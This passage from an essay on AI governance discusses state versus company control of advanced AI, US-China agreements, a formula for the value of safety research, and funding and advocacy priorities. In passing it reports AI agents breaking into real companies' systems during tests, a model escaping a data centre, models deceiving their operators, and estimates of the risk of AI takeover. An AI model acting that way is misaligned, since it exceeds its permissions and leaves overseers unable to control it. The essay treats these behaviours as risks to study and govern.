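Bostrom thinks property rights may be more durable than an institution that governments invent in a hurry. Wealthy and powerful people who own shares would have a personal reason to resist a state takeover. Rivals would also have something to lose by attacking the company, and less to fear if the company succeeded.

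Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, shared all the benefits of a national project equally and foreigners got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom guesses that it would be 0.90 to 0.92 under global share ownership, which is terrible but slightly better. He adds that a national project might not stay under democratic control. Harry Truman was vice president but learned about the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt died.

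The calculation compares profits more convincingly than power, because shares can carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, some shares have 1,000 votes each and others have one. If founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative, but a Chinese sovereign fund would want to know who held the 1,000-vote shares.

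Sharing could still change the incentives considerably. Suppose the winner of the two-state game had to give 3 of its 10 points to the loser. A state would then benefit from racing against a rival that holds back only if the probability of losing control were below 0.12, instead of 0.25. It would benefit from joining a race that its rival had begun only if that probability were below 0.25, instead of 0.70.

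But the states would have to trust that they would be paid, and critics question whether they could. A government with a monopoly on force can cancel shareholders' rights if it thinks its survival is at stake, and Hegseth threatened Anthropic with compulsion over much less. Putting data centres abroad would make such a seizure harder, but it would also give foreign governments a chance to copy the AI model. In the version with one company, Washington would subsidise that company and restrict its competitors' access to chips, so Beijing might see it as a national project despite its stock-market listing. Bostrom calls the proposal very imperfect and claims only that it compares well with the alternatives, especially if AGI is close. It would do more to reduce the fear of losing than to make the technology safe, which would still depend on what governments required of the company.

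### What states have agreed so far

The most direct agreement about military AI is a one-sentence statement from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to see whether software has taken over part of the decision. It also doesn't cover the information humans use to decide. An officer could approve a launch because of a false AI report, much as American personnel nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, since the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help launch its missiles if its leaders were killed, and a weaker state might be tempted to automate.

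Summits on responsible military AI have produced only non-binding texts, and support for them has been falling. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

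Talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty. The main group works by consensus, so any military power can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging progress, and the United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it. Even a successful treaty on weapons that choose their own targets might not cover a model that escaped from a data centre, because the model might not count as a weapon.

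In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, leaving out the dispute over chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite American accusations that China steals AI technology. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

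The two governments used different names for what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is only Trump's term for AI, so the American name doesn't commit the two sides to discussing superintelligence.

Progress after the summit was slow. A week later, the United States was still planning to propose the notification system, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). In November, Bessent said that the governments also intended to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to discuss human oversight. He gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how alerts would work (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence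 Incidents*, 2026).

An alert channel could prevent a misunderstanding. That has some value after a summer in which American models broke into real companies' systems during tests. If another model entered a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese government might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick message could help clear that up. But the channel would not limit what either country builds, and each side would decide for itself what to report. Exchanges on testing may be more valuable in the long run because they could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

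Britain's Manchester Compact is more ambitious and less certain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries, which include the United States, China and Russia, to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Britain is also offering other countries help from its AI Security Institute, which will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

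The published outline does not mention armed forces. Its checks apply to "developers", and a military that trained its own model might claim to be exempt. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham's government wants the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, so it can't yet offer its own law as a model. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

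One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, but it excludes national defence. The table shows how common this trade-off between binding force and military coverage is.

| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Does it cover militaries? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US-China nuclear statement, 2024** | No | Yes | No |
| **Military AI summits, 2023–2026** | No | Yes | No |
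| **UN talks on autonomous weapons** | No treaty yet | Yes | Undecided |
| **Council of Europe convention, 2024** | Yes, once a state ratifies | No | Partly, through members' reports |
| **US-China alert channel, 2026** | No | Unclear | No, each side reports on itself |
| **Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027** | Probably not | Not in the published outline | Perhaps, for developers |

### What researchers can supply and what only governments can

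Alignment researchers had little to do with several of these arrangements. Diplomats and nuclear specialists had worried about automated launch decisions since the Cold War, and humanitarian groups led the campaign against autonomous weapons, although thousands of AI researchers supported it in an open letter in 2015.

Researchers' influence on the Manchester Compact is much clearer. Burnham spoke to the AI Security Institute and the heads of two labs before he announced it, and published a letter in which the institute briefed him on the risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The institute, which an earlier warning had helped to create, passed researchers'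 warning to a head of government, who turned it into a diplomatic proposal, though it is unclear whether the proposal will restrain anyone.

Researchers can also work across borders before governments are ready to. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Such a list can't bind a state, but it gives negotiators a draft that experts from both sides have accepted. Outsiders can do much of the technical work on verification. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, many of them about how to monitor chips and recognise a forbidden training run.

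Only governments can open a military base to inspectors, order a chipmaker to keep records, share satellite intelligence or punish a cheater. They also decide whether to seek an agreement, and Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technical means. Early technical work can still be useful, but a verification method that exists only in a research paper could fail to reach decision-makers, just as Fermi and Rabi's idea of a verifiable ban on the hydrogen bomb apparently never reached Truman. Its inventors therefore need contacts among the officials who would negotiate.

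States can share alignment research without needing inspectors. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about its coded locks for nuclear weapons. Governments would share some alignment methods less readily, however, because those methods also make a model more useful, whereas the locks did not improve the performance of Soviet missiles.

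## How the argument changes priorities for safety work

A government could share alignment research with a rival only if useful research already existed. So someone who accepts that states will probably control advanced AI still has to estimate how useful safety research would be in that case, and whether other work would be more useful.

### A formula for the value of research

A research result reduces risk mainly if the people who control AI development use it. Its value can be written as

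V = Σ Pᵢ × Uᵢ × Rᵢ

where Pᵢ is the chance that controller i ends up in charge, Uᵢ is uptake by that controller, and Rᵢ is the reduction in risk if that controller uses the result. The formula adds up the products for every possible controller.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 70% chance of controlling development and would use a given research result with probability 0.2. A company has the other 30% chance and would use the result with probability 0.6. If the result does equal good whoever uses it, its expected value depends only on the chance that it is used, which is (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.32. If a company were certain to be in control, that chance would be 0.60. The prospect of state control therefore cuts the expected value of the research by about half. Even certain state control would leave a third of it.

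Raising state uptake from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts the total to 0.39, while the same increase in company uptake lifts it only to 0.35. Someone who expects state control therefore has a strong reason to work on state uptake. An official who knows the research can also raise uptake for many findings at once, whereas a new finding adds only its own value. But uptake is multiplied by the value of the findings, so well-informed officials would achieve little without sound methods from researchers.

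An uptake of 0.2 might be right for a state that builds AI alone and in secret. But governments are currently directing private labs, where uptake is likely to be higher. Suppose the 70% consists of a 10% chance that the state builds its own system, with uptake of 0.2, and a 60% chance that it directs companies, with uptake of 0.5. Expected uptake is then 0.50, five-sixths of what it would be if companies were certain to control AI. How much the critics' argument lowers the value of research therefore depends heavily on what they mean by state control.

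Companies and governments have both taken up some safety research, though nobody has measured how much. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, which helped pioneer AI control, to help analyse the breach, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to study control, robustness and interpretability (how models work internally). Its current awards are about $1.5 million each, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

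National security staff also seem receptive. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. About three-quarters thought testing models was an effective way to reduce catastrophic risks, while fewer than half thought international coordination was. The respondents came through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey, so they may be more worried than their colleagues.

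Practitioners' beliefs may not change what their departments do. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and to adopt frontier models faster. The new version of the directive may drop some of the testing requirements that make military uptake look likely.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes R is positive. If a method would mainly help a tyrant command an obedient AI, R is negative for that controller and higher uptake makes matters worse.

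It also leaves out acceleration. A safety method that makes AI more useful can attract investment and bring dangerous systems closer, whoever ends up in control. Suppose this harm is 0.10 on the same scale. The research is then worth 0.22 with probable state control and 0.50 with certain company control, so the prospect of state control reduces its value by 56% instead of 47%. With a harm of 0.35, the research would be worth doing only if a company were likely to be in control. The critics' argument therefore most weakens the case for research that also speeds up AI development.

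The calculation also omits factors that would raise the value of research. A state in a race may face more danger than a company would, and so gain more from each method it uses. If R were twice as large for the state, the total in the first example would rise from 0.32 to 0.46. Research can also matter without anyone applying it. An experiment that shows a model deceiving its operators might persuade a government not to start a project.

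### Six kinds of work compared

The formula can be applied loosely to other kinds of work by asking who would have to act on each. The judgements in this table are rough and are relative to a world where companies stay in control.

| Kind of work | The state is a customer | The state directs companies | The state builds its own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Keeps its value | Loses a little | Loses much, except for cheap, published methods |
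| Public warnings | Keep their value | Gain | Gain before the project starts, then lose |
| Work inside governments and militaries | Gains a little | Gains | Gains most |
| Security of model weights | Keeps its value | Gains | Matters more, but the state may pay for it anyway |
| Verification technology | Gains a little | Gains | Gains most |
| Limits on concentrated power | Gain a little | Gain | Gain most, if they come first |

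Public warnings become more valuable when officials make more of the decisions, but how valuable depends on what the warnings are about. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* treats alerting governments to the power of AGI as a separate project from alerting them to misalignment. Someone who is already confident that states will take control has little reason to alert them to AGI's power. For everyone else, it is unclear whether doing so would help. Herd thinks government control could mean fewer AGI projects, and so fewer chances of reckless or malicious use, but also more concentrated power and a more hostile race.

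Researchers who warn about misalignment still have people to persuade, even among specialists. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Yet only one in four put the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. Most of them apparently think people could lose control of AI without a disaster. With estimates of catastrophe that low, both states in the illustrative game would race. To change their minds, a researcher would have to explain why an AI that nobody could correct would probably do enormous harm.

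The critics' argument most strengthens the case for work inside governments and militaries, because that work directly makes states more likely to act on warnings. It includes writing the tests in purchasing contracts, advising commanders and joining the offices that would supervise a project. Landau-Taylor's call to improve institutions also supports this approach, though his reforms would take much longer than training a few hundred officials. The main risk is that capable staff may also speed up a dangerous project, and secrecy may stop them from telling anyone else what they see.

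States would adopt better security for model weights because no government wants a rival to steal its AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to keep determined states out without government help, so state involvement could make the weights easier to protect. Security also preserves a leader's advantage over rivals, which gives it more room to take precautions. But security doesn't stop the owner from losing control of the model, and a state project would probably spend heavily on it without encouragement from the alignment community.

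Verification technology is most useful if states control advanced AI, since only they can make and enforce a treaty, but its usefulness depends on whether they ever want one. In the same survey, 61% of practitioners supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, although they had little confidence in international coordination to prevent catastrophe. Reliable inspection methods might increase that confidence. Companies that distrust one another could also use some of these methods.

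Limits on concentrated power fit the formula badly, because they are meant to restrain the controller. Congress or the courts would have to impose them before a project gave its leaders an overwhelming advantage. National security staff may not reliably support such limits. Of those surveyed, 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 52% supported a red line on using AI for mass surveillance.

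### Where the money and people are going

Funders are spending far more on AI safety, and much of the new money is for research. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood.

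These rows from Manifund's comparison of the main funders show the two largest and those whose plans are most relevant to state control. Some of the figures are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Relevant interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical research, security, policy |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Model safety, defence against cyber and biological attacks |
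| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | International cooperation, including with China |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Off switches, controls built into hardware |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10 million | Verification, concentrated power |

(Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a wider range of grants.)

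The 13 funders on Manifund's list add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. The totals don't show how much goes to each kind of work, but the fund that names both verification and concentrated power among its priorities is one of the smallest, and it also pays for work on several other risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a separate prize of $5 million to $20 million for frontier labs that begin inspecting one another. Such inspections could give governments some practical experience to use if they ever negotiate a treaty.

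A shortage of people limits safety work more than a shortage of money does. Coefficient Giving writes that its own limited staff time restricts what it can achieve, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. For someone who expects state control, priorities are therefore largely about careers. A US citizen who could get a security clearance might do more good in a government testing office than as one more researcher at a well-funded lab.

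*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that too few people talk to those in power. It estimates that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate and suggests a ratio of one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. It also estimates that only about a fifth of the roughly 500 people worldwide in non-technical AI safety work are approaching officials and journalists. The author acknowledges a conflict of interest, because CeSIA does this kind of work.

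The essay's most striking evidence is a pair of estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if only a handful of people at each company work on safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown, though he later raised the second figure to 19%. These are one forecaster's guesses, and they don't show that advocacy is worth more than research. An agreement would help partly by giving researchers time to develop safety methods and companies time to apply them. In the formula, political will raises uptake, which makes good research more valuable.

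### Public campaigning and quiet work with officials

Quiet work with officials is the more direct way to get states to act on warnings. *The invisible side of AI governance*, by a co-founder of CeSIA, recommends that advisers start by helping officials with whatever the officials are working on that month, then raise the risks that most worry the advisers once they have earned trust. CeSIA used this approach to add questions on whistleblowers and severe risks to an international reporting framework for AI companies. The essay argues that in France, talking to the two or three people who matter in the executive is better than trying to persuade the whole parliament. That reasoning is even stronger for military AI, because the executive commands the armed forces.

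This access is fragile, as the essay acknowledges. It can disappear after an election, and advisers who want to keep it tend to propose only what officials already find acceptable. It may also have become harder to get. Leicht observes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023 advocates were talking to politicians who had hardly thought about AI. Politicians now have opinions, and some wrongly consider themselves experts.

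If a government has little interest in AI safety, one option is to offer it safety policies that also serve its other goals, as Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes. This suits militaries well because they already want secure models that resist tampering. But it can't produce rules that a government's leaders actively dislike, such as limits on their own power.

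Public campaigning can produce such rules, because legislators have to win elections. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But respondents give up nothing by saying so, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* notes that few voters mention AI when asked what concerns them most. Still, the essay counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. It also reports that one campaigner in Canada brought together members of parliament from several parties and prompted hearings on superintelligence.

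Human extinction, the risk that worries the alignment community most, may be the hardest AI harm to campaign on. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial in which the Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. Campaigners could talk about jobs or child safety instead, but a government could address those concerns without changing its military projects.

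Advocates disagree about which approach the field neglects. The Social Change Lab concluded that most advocacy has been "insider-focused", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, while *The invisible side of AI governance* argues that the community underrates quiet work. Both could be right, since the latter's complaint is partly about which work people discuss and reward, and private meetings are very hard to count.

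Quiet work with officials and public campaigning can support each other. CeSIA commissioned a French poll on red lines for AI and uses the result to assure officials that they can back a measure without political risk. For someone who expects state control, quiet work seems better suited to getting a government to use safety methods, and public campaigning to getting laws that restrain the government. Campaigning is more urgent because the public may not know there is anything to oppose once a project is secret.
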